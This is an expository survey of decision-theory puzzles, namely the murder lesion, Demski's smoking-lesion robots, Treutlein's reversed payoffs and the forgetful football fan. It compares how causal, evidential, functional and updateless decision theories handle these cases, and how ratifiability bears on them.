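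Egan could object that it still permits shooting. Joyce replies that intuitions against shooting may come from a well-documented bias towards the status quo. He redescribes the case so that Alfred is about to murder ten innocent people unless somebody shoots him. The outcomes are now worth 0 for a hit, −10 for refraining, and −40 for a miss. Each figure is 10 lower than before, so the options compare as they did in expected utility, but some people are now much less comfortable about refraining. This is some evidence that the original intuition is unreliable, although people may also be reacting to the ten murders. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon explores an alternative to treating the aversion to risk as a mistake, using Lara Buchak's theory, which gives risk its own weight in expected utility.

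The intuition is harder to dismiss when the correlation is very strong. Suppose Mary would be 99.9% sure that she had the lesion if she shot, and 99.9% sure that she didn't if she refrained. Joyce maintains that Mary should still end up indifferent between shooting and refraining. Almost everyone who shoots misses, but almost everyone who refrains would very likely have hit. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because they no longer think of Mary's choice as free when the correlation is so strong.

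Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein reject this answer in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They discuss Joyce's own version, in which people with the lesion always miss and everyone else always hits, so the equilibrium probability of the lesion is 0.25. They assume that a CDT agent will shoot as often as she expects to. If the correlation is nearly perfect, she then shoots about a quarter of the time, almost always misses, and averages −7.5, while someone who never shoots gets 0. They say the 25% figure holds however strong the correlation is. This is a slip, because 0.25 is the probability of the lesion, and the probability of shooting gets close to it only when the correlation is nearly perfect. Joyce also permits the agent never to shoot. Still, a theory that permits an act that almost always ends in disaster needs a better defence than doubts about free choice.

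The evidence that is supposed to drive Mary's deliberation also raises a difficulty. She calculates the figure of 6.2 from statistics that are the same for everyone in the population. Someone with the lesion would get the same answer as someone without it, so it is unclear how the answer could be a sign of the lesion. If all 1,000 people deliberated as Joyce describes, they would all end up giving themselves a 22% chance of having the lesion, when only 5% of them have it.

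Mary's inclination is evidence of the lesion only if people with the lesion are more likely to have that inclination. Perhaps they feel ready to act on the calculation while other people lose their nerve. But then Mary may notice that she is losing her nerve, which is a sign that she doesn't have the lesion and would hit if she shot.

Joyce lists several ways in which the lesion might work. It might act only through Mary's beliefs and desires, cause the act directly, or go on influencing her throughout her deliberation. He thinks his argument doesn't depend on which is correct, because the case is a problem for CDT only if her inclination is evidence about the lesion. If it isn't, her chance of having the lesion stays at 5% however strongly she leans towards shooting, and Joyce says she should then shoot. That seems correct, so CDT's advice can be "shoot" or "do either", depending on whether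 her inclination is evidence about the lesion, which Egan doesn't specify.

Whether Mary shoots under UDT depends mainly on which version she uses. With updateless EDT, she refrains, because the policy of shooting is as much a sign of the lesion as the act is. With a causal version, she evaluates her policy at the original 5% and shoots, assuming the policy can't depend on her inclination.

### What FDT advises

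Soares and Levinstein argue that applying FDT to this case by replacing Mary's act with the output of her decision function, and otherwise calculating as CDT does, would contradict the problem. Once an agent's probabilities, utilities, and picture of what depends on what are fixed, so is the output of FDT. A lesion can't change that output, any more than it could change the sum of two numbers, so it must instead affect whether the agent does what FDT recommends.

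In the 2017 conference version of their paper, they therefore call the case "underspecified" from the point of view of a functional decision theorist. This is a milder criticism than calling it ill-posed, because they think the missing details can be filled in, and that the correct answer may depend on how they are filled in.

Soares and Levinstein work through one possibility, using Joyce's payoffs and a population in which 20% have the lesion. Some people tend to shoot automatically and others tend to refrain automatically. The lesion makes the tendency to shoot more likely. When neither tendency takes over, the person does whatever FDT recommends. Soares and Levinstein leave the probabilities as variables. If 90% of people with the lesion tend to shoot, 90% of people without it tend to refrain, and either tendency takes over 90% of the time, then 1,000 people divide up as follows.

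| | Shoot automatically | Refrain automatically | Follow FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 162 | 18 | 20 |
| No lesion | 72 | 648 | 80 |

FDT makes a difference only to the 100 people in the last column. One in five of them has the lesion, just as in the whole population, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 to each of them on average, and FDT recommends it. More than half of all shooters will then miss, and shooters will average about −11.8. That average is low because it includes the automatic shooters, who would shoot whatever FDT recommended. But the population's total payoff is 200 higher than it would be if those 100 people refrained.

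FDT's advice is right for this version. A CDT agent would also shoot here, and so would an EDT agent who knew that she was in the last column, because within that group her choice is no evidence of the lesion. But this version lacks the feature that made Egan's case difficult. Soares and Levinstein have solved a case closer to the one that Joyce sets aside as harmless.

Other details lead to the opposite advice. In Joyce's telling, the lesion "fortifies their nerve". Suppose, then, that everyone can decide to shoot, but that only 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of the others can actually pull the trigger. Anyone who decides to refrain does refrain. In this version, deciding to shoot is worth

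0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4.

FDT now recommends refraining. So do CDT and EDT, if Mary's options are deciding to shoot and deciding to refrain. A decision to shoot is not evidence of the lesion here, but it is more likely to take effect in someone who will miss. This version fits the story at least as well as the one with automatic shooters, and no theory's recommendation depends on reaching an equilibrium.

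Soares and Levinstein treat the psychopath button differently. They assume that being a psychopath is partly a matter of what one would do in various circumstances, and so depends on the function that one's way of deciding computes. When an FDT agent imagines pressing the button, she also imagines being a psychopath, so she refrains. They acknowledge that one could model the button like the murder lesion, with psychopathy as a separate condition that partly controls the agent's acts. On that model, an FDT agent would presumably press the button if psychopaths were rare enough. To apply FDT, Paul would first have to work out whether being a psychopath depends on how he decides or only interferes with it, and Egan's story doesn't settle that.

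## Robots that do not know what they want: the "Smoking Lesion Steelman"

Soares and Levinstein object to the murder lesion problem on the grounds that no lesion can alter the output of a fixed decision function. The same objection applies to the smoking lesion. Suppose everyone in a population follows EDT and has the same beliefs and desires. If EDT recommends not smoking, nobody smokes, with or without the lesion. Carriers then smoke no more than anyone else, so the correlation that was their reason for not smoking doesn't exist.

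Abram Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. A steelman is the strongest version of someone else's argument, and Demski tries to build a version of the smoking lesion that escapes the objection.

### Can the correlation exist?

Under EDT, an agent conditions on everything she knows, which may include the fact that she follows EDT. She therefore needs to know whether the lesion makes a difference among people like her, but the statistics come from ordinary people, few of whom follow EDT. If people like her never smoke, P(lesion | smoke) is undefined for them. Yudkowsky and Soares state EDT so that an agent ignores any act to which she gives probability zero. They cite Wolfgang Spohn's observation that, with extreme enough prior beliefs, such an agent could do anything, whatever else she knows.

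Rare slips would give the probability a value. Suppose followers of EDT smoke by accident one time in a hundred, and carriers slip no more often than others. Then smoking is not evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking. They all smoke, and again there is no correlation. If carriers slip more often, the resulting correlation comes from slips rather than choices, so Ahmed's reply about slips applies.

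A reply to the forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* extends the objection to lesions that act on reasoning. It argues that if the lesion doesn't affect a person's reasoning, a choice she reaches by reasoning isn't correlated with cancer, and she should smoke. If the lesion does affect her reasoning, the question is ill-defined, because some strategies may be unavailable to her, or available only with some probability. This second argument is too quick, because both the vivid and the steady weighers from earlier could smoke or refrain, and only the probabilities differed. But those people were not all following EDT correctly, so they don't show that the correlation can exist among people who are.

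For that, Demski needs agents who all follow EDT but choose differently because of a hidden cause. They must differ in something that EDT uses but that they don't know about themselves, and he makes this their utility function.

### Why Demski wanted such a case

Demski suspected that nobody needs CDT. The original arguments for it rely on cases such as Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, where CDT agents predictably end up poorer than EDT agents. Critics ask such agents, "Why ain'cha rich?" The smoking lesion isn't open to that reply, which made it a popular argument for CDT on the forums, but Demski thought it was ill-posed. That left XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent pays a blackmailer even though paying doesn't prevent the harm she fears. Updateless EDT refuses to pay, and Demski already accepted that agents should be updateless, so this case gave him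 no reason to prefer CDT either. He then looked for a case that CDT gets right and updateless EDT gets wrong.

### The robots and the hunter

Each of Demski's robots has two parts. Its epistemic module holds probabilities and, in a CDT robot, beliefs about causes. Its decision module combines these with the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each act. The epistemic module has no information about which utility function the decision module uses. The robot can't read its own source code or observe its decision module at work, so it can find out what it wants only from its actions. This blocks the tickle defence.

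A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1, because a smoke costs something to obtain. Both types value their own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys them all, whether they smoke or not. The robots know all this but have no access to the list, so they can't use their own serial numbers to work out which type they are.

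| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

No smoke-lover survives, so some of these outcomes can't happen, but they still matter because a smoke-lover doesn't know that it is one. Its calculation includes the chance that it belongs to the other type and will survive, and it values that outcome with a smoke-lover's utility function. (In a comment on the post, Johannes Treutlein says the real fault is combining the two in this way.) For a smoke-lover, the payoffs are the same as in the original smoking lesion, with the hunter in place of the cancer, so EDT again favours refraining whenever the chance of destruction is more than 0.1 higher given smoking than given refraining.

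### What EDT robots do

Demski assumes that every robot occasionally acts at random, a practice called exploration. This keeps the probability of each act above zero. The other robots have no reason to smoke, so they smoke only when exploring.

The smoke-lovers must smoke at some intermediate rate that makes smoking and refraining equally good. If they all refrained except when exploring, smoking would give no evidence about a robot's type, and each of them would prefer to smoke for the extra 10. If they all smoked, smoking would be a nearly certain sign of destruction, so its expected value would be about −90, compared with about 0 for refraining.

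Let n be the share of smoke-lovers among all robots, and suppose they smoke k times as often as the exploration rate. Smoke-lovers then make up kn / (kn + 1 − n) of those who smoke. Hardly any robot smokes, so their share among those who refrain stays very close to n. The two acts are equally good for a smoke-lover when the shares differ by 0.1:

kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1,

which gives

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²).

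When half the robots are smoke-lovers, k is 1.5. With an exploration rate of 1%, 2,000 robots divide up as follows.

| | Smoke | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lovers | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |
| Other robots | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 25 robots that smoke, 60% are smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of those that refrain. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50, and refraining is also worth about −50. If smoke-lovers smoked more often, smoking would be worse news and they would cut back; the reverse would happen if they smoked less often. Demski supposes that a little noise in the robots' calculations leads indifferent robots to smoke at this particular rate.

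The formula for k holds only while n is below 0.9. Above that, most of the robots that refrain are doomed too, so even if smoking were certain proof of being a smoke-lover, it would raise the chance of destruction by less than 0.1. Smoke-lovers therefore smoke in large numbers. As they do so, smoke-lovers become rarer among the robots that refrain, and refraining becomes better news. The balance comes when 90% of the robots that refrain are smoke-lovers. If p is the probability that a smoke-lover smokes, and exploration is negligible, this means

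(1 − p)n / (1 − pn) = 0.9, so p = 10 − 9/n.

A commenter on the post worked out both results and confirmed them with a short simulation.

| Share of smoke-lovers | How often a smoke-lover smokes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 times the exploration rate |
| 50% | 1.5 times the exploration rate |
| 80% | 2.25 times the exploration rate |
| 95% | 53% of the time |
| 99% | 91% of the time |

So a hidden cause can be correlated with the choices of agents who all follow EDT, and Demski has answered the ill-posedness objection. But the correlation is much weaker than in the usual story. If 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers were smoke-lovers, smoke-lovers following EDT would keep quitting until the gap between those proportions fell to 0.1. Skyrms's deliberating agent, who could not quite settle on refraining, stopped at the same gap for the same reason.

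The equilibrium also changes what is wrong with EDT's advice. A smoke-lover finds the two acts equally good, so it may smoke under EDT. The mistake is to treat the acts as equal when smoking would give the smoke-lover 10 more units of utility and have no effect on the hunter.

### What CDT robots do

A CDT smoke-lover assigns the same probability, n, to being on the list whether it smokes or refrains. If n is 0.5, smoking is worth −40 and refraining −50, so it smokes. For one of the other robots, smoking is worth −51 and refraining −50, so it refrains. The differences of 10 and 1 are the same for every value of n.

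Among CDT robots, then, smoking reveals a robot's type almost perfectly. A smoke-lover that has decided to smoke can conclude the hunter will almost certainly destroy it. Unlike Mary in the murder lesion case, it has no reason to reconsider, because smoking is still worth −90 and refraining −100. Smoking is therefore its only ratifiable option.

The hunter destroys the same robots whichever theory they follow. CDT smoke-lovers receive −90 each, while EDT smoke-lovers average about −99.9 in the population of 2,000, because nearly all of them refrain from smoking and are destroyed anyway. Any given smoke-lover does better by smoking, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection applies to EDT here. A defender of EDT could point out that in the EDT population the robots that refrain average about −49.9 and those that smoke about −54.4, but smoking looks worse in that comparison only because smoke-lovers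 make up a larger share of the smokers.

### Why choosing a policy in advance doesn't help

Updateless EDT helps when an observation would lead an agent to choose badly, as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The robots make no such observation. Demski defines an updateless agent as one that uses its decision theory once, as soon as it comes into existence, to choose a policy. At that point a smoke-lover already has its utility function, and its epistemic module already has no information about that function. Choosing a policy of smoking is therefore as strong a sign of being a smoke-lover as smoking is, and the equilibrium is the same. Demski concludes that the robot has no less-informed standpoint from which it would choose better.

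This depends on when the choice is made. Imagine an engineer who writes one program for the whole production line before any robot has a type, and who values each robot's outcome by that robot's own utility function. A program that makes a robot smoke if its utility function favours smoking gives smoke-lovers an extra 10 and doesn't change the others' payoffs. Its average payoff is −45, against −50 for a program that never has robots smoke. Choosing it gives the engineer no evidence about how many smoke-lovers there will be, so an engineer who followed EDT would choose it too. To reach the engineer's standpoint, a robot would have to set aside both its observations and the utility function it uses to rank policies.

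One commenter suggested that robots could get the same benefit by committing to a program that has access to their utility estimates, even though their epistemic modules lack that access. The commenter thought that in one equilibrium, both types would commit to CDT with this access. Smoke-lovers would then smoke and the other robots would refrain. Because both types would make the same commitment, it would be no evidence of a robot's type. The commenter admitted that there would also be worse equilibria, because the other robots would gain nothing by switching.

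Demski answered that the other robots would expect to lose by switching. These robots don't know their own type, so they must allow that they might be smoke-lovers and that the new program will make them smoke. If the two types are equally common and the commitment is no evidence either way, they value the commitment at 0.5 × −101 = −50.5, compared with −50 for refraining, so they decline.

A smoke-lover would value the same commitment at −45 and would like to make it. But if only smoke-lovers make it, making it is a sign of being one. The commitment is then worth about −90, and declining about 0. Smoke-lovers would therefore commit only a little more often than robots do by accident, and EDT would still have its original problem. The commenter accepted Demski's answer.

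The other robots might prefer to build a CDT successor and write a dislike of smoking into it by hand. Demski thinks this wouldn't work either, because the choice would be evidence of what the robot wants, and that would probably cancel any reason for switching. He is less certain about more elaborate programs, but expects that choosing any useful one would reveal too much about the robot's motives.

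Updateless CDT avoids this problem because it holds the probability of being a smoke-lover fixed when it compares policies. It therefore picks the policy on which only smoke-lovers smoke.

### What FDT advises

There seems to be no published account of what FDT advises the robots, so we have to work it out from the theory's definition. The two types have the same beliefs but different utility functions, so they compute different functions, and a robot's epistemic module can't determine which one the robot computes. To apply FDT, we therefore have to decide which function's output the robot should vary when it compares smoking with refraining.

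The robot could imagine changing the output of whichever function it computes. Its chance of being a smoke-lover then stays at 0.5, so a smoke-lover gets the same values as under CDT, −40 for smoking and −50 for refraining. Alternatively, its decision module could specify the function that smoke-lovers compute and change only that. If the robot is in fact the other type, it refrains regardless of the output it imagines for smoke-lovers, so smoking is worth 0.5 × −90 = −45 and refraining is still worth −50. Either way, smoke-lovers should smoke, and by similar calculations the other robots should refrain.

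The hunter's list depends on each robot's utility function, which also helps determine what the robot decides. Someone might therefore object that when a robot imagines deciding to smoke, perhaps it should also imagine being on the list. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an FDT agent asks what would happen if the process she actually uses reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if she used a different process. The robot's utility function is part of that process, so it stays fixed, and so does the list. Being a smoke-lover also differs from being a psychopath on Soares and Levinstein's account, because a smoke-lover is still a smoke-lover if it never smokes.

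This result depends on how FDT imagines different outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version, in which the agent would condition on her function having a certain output. They can't define it yet because they have no formal account of conditional probability for a false mathematical statement. The robots' case may be easier, since a robot doesn't know which function it computes and can give each output some probability. If it conditioned on the output, smoking would again be a sign of being a smoke-lover, and the evidential version of FDT would have the same equilibrium as EDT. Standard FDT agrees with CDT here and disagrees with updateless EDT.

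### Is it only bad design?

One objection is that nobody should build such a robot, and Demski concedes that "this is simply a bad agent design". If the epistemic module had access to the utility function, each smoke-lover would know that the hunter was coming and would smoke under EDT as well. On this view, the robot should be designed better, and the problem gives no reason to adopt CDT.

Demski replies that the design is not an unrealistic extrapolation of the AI systems of 2017 and, more importantly here, that it reasonably models one kind of human ignorance about our own values. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* argued that an agent can reliably maximise her expected utility without knowing what her utilities are, and the robots show how that could happen. Part of Huttegger's reply to Lewis also does not apply to them. He held that we should judge a theory by its advice to agents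 who can follow it, and these robots can follow EDT without error. They put both probabilities and utilities into the calculation, and lack only a belief about which utilities those are.

Still, Demski would have liked an example without an obvious design flaw and had none to offer. A commenter tried to supply one. An agent can attempt a mission that has even odds of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. It can first run a computation that lowers its payoff by 10 and will put the chance of success at either 1% or 99%. Running the computation and attempting the mission only if the odds are good has an expected value of 34.5, while attempting it without the computation has an expected value of −450. The commenter argued that EDT could not recommend always running the computation. If agents always ran it, only those that found good odds would attempt the mission, so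 attempting it would look like a sign of good odds even to an agent that had skipped the computation.

The example fails because, as a reply points out, an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including the fact that it has not yet run the computation. The commenter came to agree that the example rested on a confusion, but thought it still gave a rough idea of how badly designed an agent must be before EDT and CDT recommend different acts.

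It doesn't follow that every case involves such a flaw. Demski allows that the result may depend on the details of his robots, but also suggests that other kinds of self-ignorance may be harder to avoid. A lesion that changes how someone weighs reasons is a plausible example, since we can't simply redesign a person to know about the change.

### What CDT might be for

The robot example rests on a more general claim about why anyone would want CDT, which Demski thinks he found in an academic paper he could no longer trace. EDT and CDT would agree for an ideal agent that could condition on every input to its decision process. Real agents often can't observe some of those inputs, and EDT then treats an agent's acts as evidence about the unobserved ones. CDT corrects this error by cutting the connections that would have been screened off if the agent could have observed every input.

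Let i stand for the inputs that the agent can't observe, and V(a, i) for the value that EDT would give to act a if she knew them. Suppose that, once i is known, the act gives no further evidence about anything it doesn't cause. Then

EDT without knowledge of i: Σ P(i | a) × V(a, i)

CDT without knowledge of i: Σ P(i) × V(a, i)

Both formulas average the values that a fully informed agent would use. Under EDT the weights change with the act, so an act's value can rise or fall merely because the act makes some inputs more probable, whereas under CDT the weights are fixed. In the robots' case, i is the robot's type. Smoking is better by 10 for either type according to a smoke-lover's utility function, so any average with fixed weights also favours smoking.

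Demski hoped that a formal version of this argument might persuade even an EDT agent to adopt CDT. The failed commitment suggests this would be hard. A smoke-lover that uses EDT to evaluate the switch sees switching as a sign that it is a smoke-lover, and so as bad news.

CDT's correction does not always work either. Fixed weights are sure to favour the right act only if the same act is best whatever the unobserved inputs are. If the best act depends on those inputs, an average over all the possibilities can favour an act that is wrong for the agent's actual inputs, and her choice may contain the information she needs to avoid the mistake. Treutlein's comment reverses the payoffs to produce such a case, where EDT uses that information and CDT discards it. Demski moved away from treating CDT as the remedy. In *CDT=EDT?*, his introduction to the series of posts that opens with the smoking robots,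 he says he found reasons to reject all the arguments that had seemed to him to favour CDT, and began to argue that the two theories are the same in the cases he considers most important.

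## Reversed payoffs and the forgetful football fan: where causal reasoning discards evidence

Demski designed his smoking robots as a case that CDT gets right and EDT gets wrong. In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein kept the robots and the hunter but changed the payoffs to produce a case that CDT seems to get wrong.

His robots don't care whether they live or die. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure but later makes it ill, a loss of 100 units. If the hunter destroys it first, it never falls ill. The other robots lose 100 units by smoking, whether or not the hunter destroys them.

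| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | 10 | −90 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Either type refrains | 0 | 0 |

The hunter still destroys every smoke-lover and no other robot. Each smoke-lover would therefore gain 10 by smoking, but it doesn't know that it is a smoke-lover. If half the robots are, a CDT smoke-lover values smoking at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40,

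and refrains. An EDT smoke-lover takes into account what smoking would show. The other robots never have a reason to smoke, so a robot that smokes is almost certainly a smoke-lover, and the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill. Smoking is then worth about 10, and the robot smokes.

CDT would recommend smoking if smoke-lovers made up more than 90% of all robots. But Treutlein doubts that any variant of CDT can handle every case of this kind. Unless the robot is certain of its type from the start, a bad enough illness will always deter it from smoking. If 99% of robots are smoke-lovers, an illness with a utility of −1,100 is enough, since 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,090 = −1.

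EDT's success isn't guaranteed, because a population of EDT robots could settle on either smoking or refraining. Treutlein assumes that the other robots never smoke, whereas in Demski's population every robot occasionally acts at random. Suppose there are equal numbers of each type, and smoke-lovers also smoke only at random. Half of all smokers are then smoke-lovers, so smoking is worth −40 under EDT as well, and smoke-lovers keep refraining. EDT favours smoking only if smoke-lovers smoke more than nine times as often as the others. Above that ratio, the more they smoke, the more strongly smoking indicates that a robot is a smoke-lover, so EDT values smoking more and all the smoke-lovers take it up.

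### Treutlein's diagnosis

Demski blamed EDT's mistake on the robot's inability to condition on some inputs to its decision. Treutlein replies that the formula is at fault, and that lacking some information isn't a mistake in itself. The formula multiplies a probability by a utility for each type the robot might be. The epistemic module supplies the probability without access to the robot's type, while the decision module supplies the utility, always using a smoke-lover's utility function. The −90 in the calculation above therefore describes a robot that doesn't exist, one that enjoys smoking as a smoke-lover does but isn't a smoke-lover.

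An agent who doesn't know her own utilities would ordinarily value each possibility by the utility function she would have if it were true. If the robots did this, both types would calculate the same expected utilities and act alike. A robot's act would then be no evidence of its type, and EDT would agree with CDT. With the reversed payoffs, smoking would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and every robot would refrain. With Demski's original payoffs, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining −50, so every robot would smoke.

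This removes the disagreement but leaves some robots worse off. In the reversed case each smoke-lover gives up 10, and in the original case each of the other robots loses 1 on a smoke it doesn't want. The consistent formula makes no use of the fact that the decision module already had the right utility function.

### A cursed sword

Another commenter thought that CDT gives the right advice in Treutlein's case and retold it to show why. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, who may not know which they are. An enchanted sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which good people value at 10. It makes an evil person itch for the rest of her life, which lowers her payoff by 100. A good person who doesn't know that she is good therefore has the same payoffs as a smoke-lover, 10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil.

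The commenter argues that if she believes most people are evil, she should leave the sword alone, as CDT recommends. She might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and conclude that she is good, but the problem as stated doesn't include that evidence. The commenter thinks the case for leaving the sword is very strong in an imagined society where people learn about their own decision-making only by seeing what they decide.

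CDT's caution looks sensible in this story, but people in this society can still learn about themselves from what they decide, and what they learn depends on what other good people do. If good people leave the sword alone, the few who take it do so by accident, and most of them will be evil. If good people take it and evil people don't, anyone who finds herself reaching for it is probably good. Both customs can be stable under EDT, and the second is better because good people gain 10 and evil people lose nothing. Under CDT, good people never adopt the second custom in a mostly evil society.

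With these payoffs, unlike with Demski's, FDT's recommendation depends on which function a smoke-lover imagines changing. If it imagines changing whichever function it computes, smoking is worth −40, as under CDT. If it imagines changing only the function that smoke-lovers compute, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it should smoke.

Updateless CDT also gives a value of 5 to the policy where only smoke-lovers smoke, provided the robot can choose a policy that depends on its utility function. Updateless EDT again agrees with ordinary EDT.

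### The fan and his mugs

Treutlein's comment and some other considerations nearly made Demski give up on CDT. On 2 October 2017 he posted a sequel, *Smoking Lesion Steelman II*, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists among new research write-ups. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on decision theory.)

Demski asked whether real agents have hidden inputs like the robots' utility functions, and whether CDT handles them well. One candidate is a cosmic ray that strikes a computer and changes the result of a calculation. An agent might protect itself by noticing that it is about to do something bizarre and inferring that it has malfunctioned. CDT could cut the link this inference depends on. Demski thinks redundant calculations are the proper protection anyway, but the example suggests that CDT can discard useful evidence.

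His main example is an absent-minded football fan who always forgets which team is his favourite. When he buys memorabilia, he almost always picks his own team's on impulse. He loves having his team's things and would hate to have another team's. He is looking at mugs for several teams and wonders whether to buy one.

To put numbers on it, suppose there are four teams, that the right mug is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, and that 95% of the mugs he buys are the right ones. Under EDT, buying any particular mug is worth

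0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9,

because the fact that he chose it is strong evidence that it is his team's. Under CDT, each team keeps its original chance of 25%, so each mug is worth

0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5,

and he buys nothing.

Demski credits Tom Everitt with pointing out that CDT doesn't use all the available information when an agent plans. The fan's favourite team influences his choice of mug, but not the other way round. A CDT agent therefore holds the probability of each team fixed while he compares the mugs. This stops him from thinking that buying a mug could change his favourite team, but it also stops him from learning which team it is.

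The fan's problem may seem as ill-posed as the original smoking lesion, since it isn't obvious how someone who strictly follows EDT or CDT could lean towards the right team. Demski answers that the fan's decision procedure might calculate expected utilities as usual and then add a tiny bonus to anything with his own team's badge. Under EDT, all four mugs tie at 9, so the bonus determines which one he buys. Under CDT, they tie at −5, and the bonus is too small to make any mug better than buying nothing.

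A defender of CDT could reply that the fan has overlooked the option of deciding to grab a mug on impulse, without choosing a team. His real preference would then determine which mug he grabbed, and CDT would value the grab at 9 too. This is a good reply if the impulse still works when he relies on it. It doesn't help if his bias operates only at the end of a calculation about particular mugs, as it does in Demski's version.

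### Why comparing gains fails

Demski had already tried to repair CDT in his reply to Treutlein. He wanted a rule under which an agent learns from its act without supposing that the act controls its type. For a choice between two acts, he proposed to pick the act with the larger gain:

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(other act)).

The agent first updates its beliefs as if it had chosen a. It then uses those beliefs to work out how much better a is than the other act. The "do" marks the second act as an outside intervention, so that act gives no further evidence about the agent.

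With the original payoffs, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking and −10 by refraining, so it smokes. With the reversed payoffs, Demski thought that smoking would gain 10 and refraining 0, but Treutlein corrected the figure for refraining. Let s be the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it refrains. With those beliefs, smoking would be worth 10s − 90(1 − s), or 100s − 90, so refraining gains 90 − 100s, which is more than 10 whenever s is below 0.8. If half the robots are smoke-lovers, s is at most about 0.5, and refraining gains at least 40. The smoke-lover therefore refrains under the rule, and Demski accepted that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

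The rule goes wrong because it compares gains calculated from different beliefs. A robot that refrains from smoking looks unlikely to be a smoke-lover, so it gets credit for avoiding an illness, even though every smoke-lover will die before suffering from it. Treutlein also noticed that the rule resembles Ralph Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory of 2013. Citing a 2012 argument by Ahmed, he suspected that such rules can lead an agent to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

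### Acts that are still best once chosen

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman II*, Demski stopped comparing gains and gave each act a test to pass. He took the idea from correlated equilibria in game theory, in which an outside source recommends an act to each player, and the arrangement is stable if every player is willing to follow the recommendation. Similarly, an agent who learns what she will choose should still be willing to choose it. In the notation used so far, act a passes if, for every alternative b,

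Σ P(state | a) × U(a and state) ≥ Σ P(state | a) × U(b and state).

The agent conditions on choosing a, then uses the resulting beliefs to compare all her options as a CDT agent would. The left side is the EDT value of a. If the right side used P(state | b) instead, it would be the EDT value of b, and the rule would be EDT. Mohajeri (2023) argues in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory* that a theory called conditional CDT does reduce to EDT.

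The table shows the test applied to a smoke-lover and to the fan. It is based on the assumptions that smoking is a nearly certain sign of being a smoke-lover, that refraining is a nearly certain sign of not being one, and that buying nothing gives the fan no evidence about his team.

| Case | Act the agent expects to choose | Its value | Value of the best alternative | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
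| Original robots | Smoke | −90 | −100 | Yes |
| Original robots | Refrain | 0 | 10 | No |
| Reversed payoffs | Smoke | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Reversed payoffs | Refrain | 0 | −90 | Yes |
| Mugs | Buy a particular mug | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| Mugs | Buy nothing | 0 | −5 | Yes |

The other robots lose by smoking in both versions, so only refraining passes for them. For a smoke-lover with the original payoffs, only smoking passes, which is the answer Demski wanted. With the reversed payoffs, a smoke-lover that expects to smoke also expects the hunter to come, and is happy to smoke. One that expects to refrain thinks it may well survive to be ill, so it has no reason to switch.

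All four mugs pass the test, and so does buying nothing. The wrong mugs pass because expecting to buy the blue mug, for example, makes the fan 95% sure that blue is his team. Demski has to assume that whatever process selects among the solutions selects the right mug. The test can give the fan a reason not to overrule an impulse, but it doesn't help him choose if he has none.

### Several solutions, or none

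Perhaps an agent with several solutions should take the one with the highest expected utility. Demski worried that this would bring back EDT's mistake, and he gave an example in a third post. The payoffs are still reversed, but smoke-lovers now hate being smoke-lovers and value it at −1,000. If a smoke-lover expects to smoke, it is nearly sure of its type, and its expected utility is about −990. If all smoke-lovers refrain, a robot that expects to refrain still has a 50% chance of being one, so its expected utility is about −500. Under the proposal, a smoke-lover therefore refrains, which only keeps it from learning its type. It is a smoke-lover in either case and would get 10 more by smoking.

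Demski concluded that the agent should use CDT to choose among the solutions as well. But CDT needs beliefs to start from, and if those beliefs must take the chosen solution into account, the agent faces the original question again. He found no independent way to settle that question, and comparing the gains from the different solutions didn't seem obviously right to him either.

Some problems have no solution among the simple acts. Suppose an agent and an opponent each show one side of a coin, and the opponent, who has some skill at predicting the agent, wins if the sides match. If the agent expects to show heads, it should expect the opponent to show heads too, so tails looks better. Likewise, heads looks better if it expects to show tails. The murder lesion has the same structure.

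In such cases Demski would have the agent randomise, using probabilities that it would not want to change once it knew them. The standard argument for equilibria in game theory shows that such probabilities exist, and here they are 50% each. This fits awkwardly with his original aim of using all the information in the act that the agent actually performs, because an agent that knows only its probabilities doesn't yet have that information. Demski replies that demanding full knowledge of the act would be inconsistent, since sometimes no act meets that demand. He follows Joyce in separating what CDT requires an agent to believe from what it requires the agent to do. On this view, the agent decides by settling on beliefs about what it will do, and may then perform any act consistent with those beliefs.

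### Ratifiability as a defence of EDT

The third post must date from October 2017, because it continues the second and Demski's *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, posted on 31 October, already relies on it. By then he had realised that his rule was Jeffrey's ratifiability condition. Joyce's version differs only in that the agent conditions on her decision rather than on the act itself.

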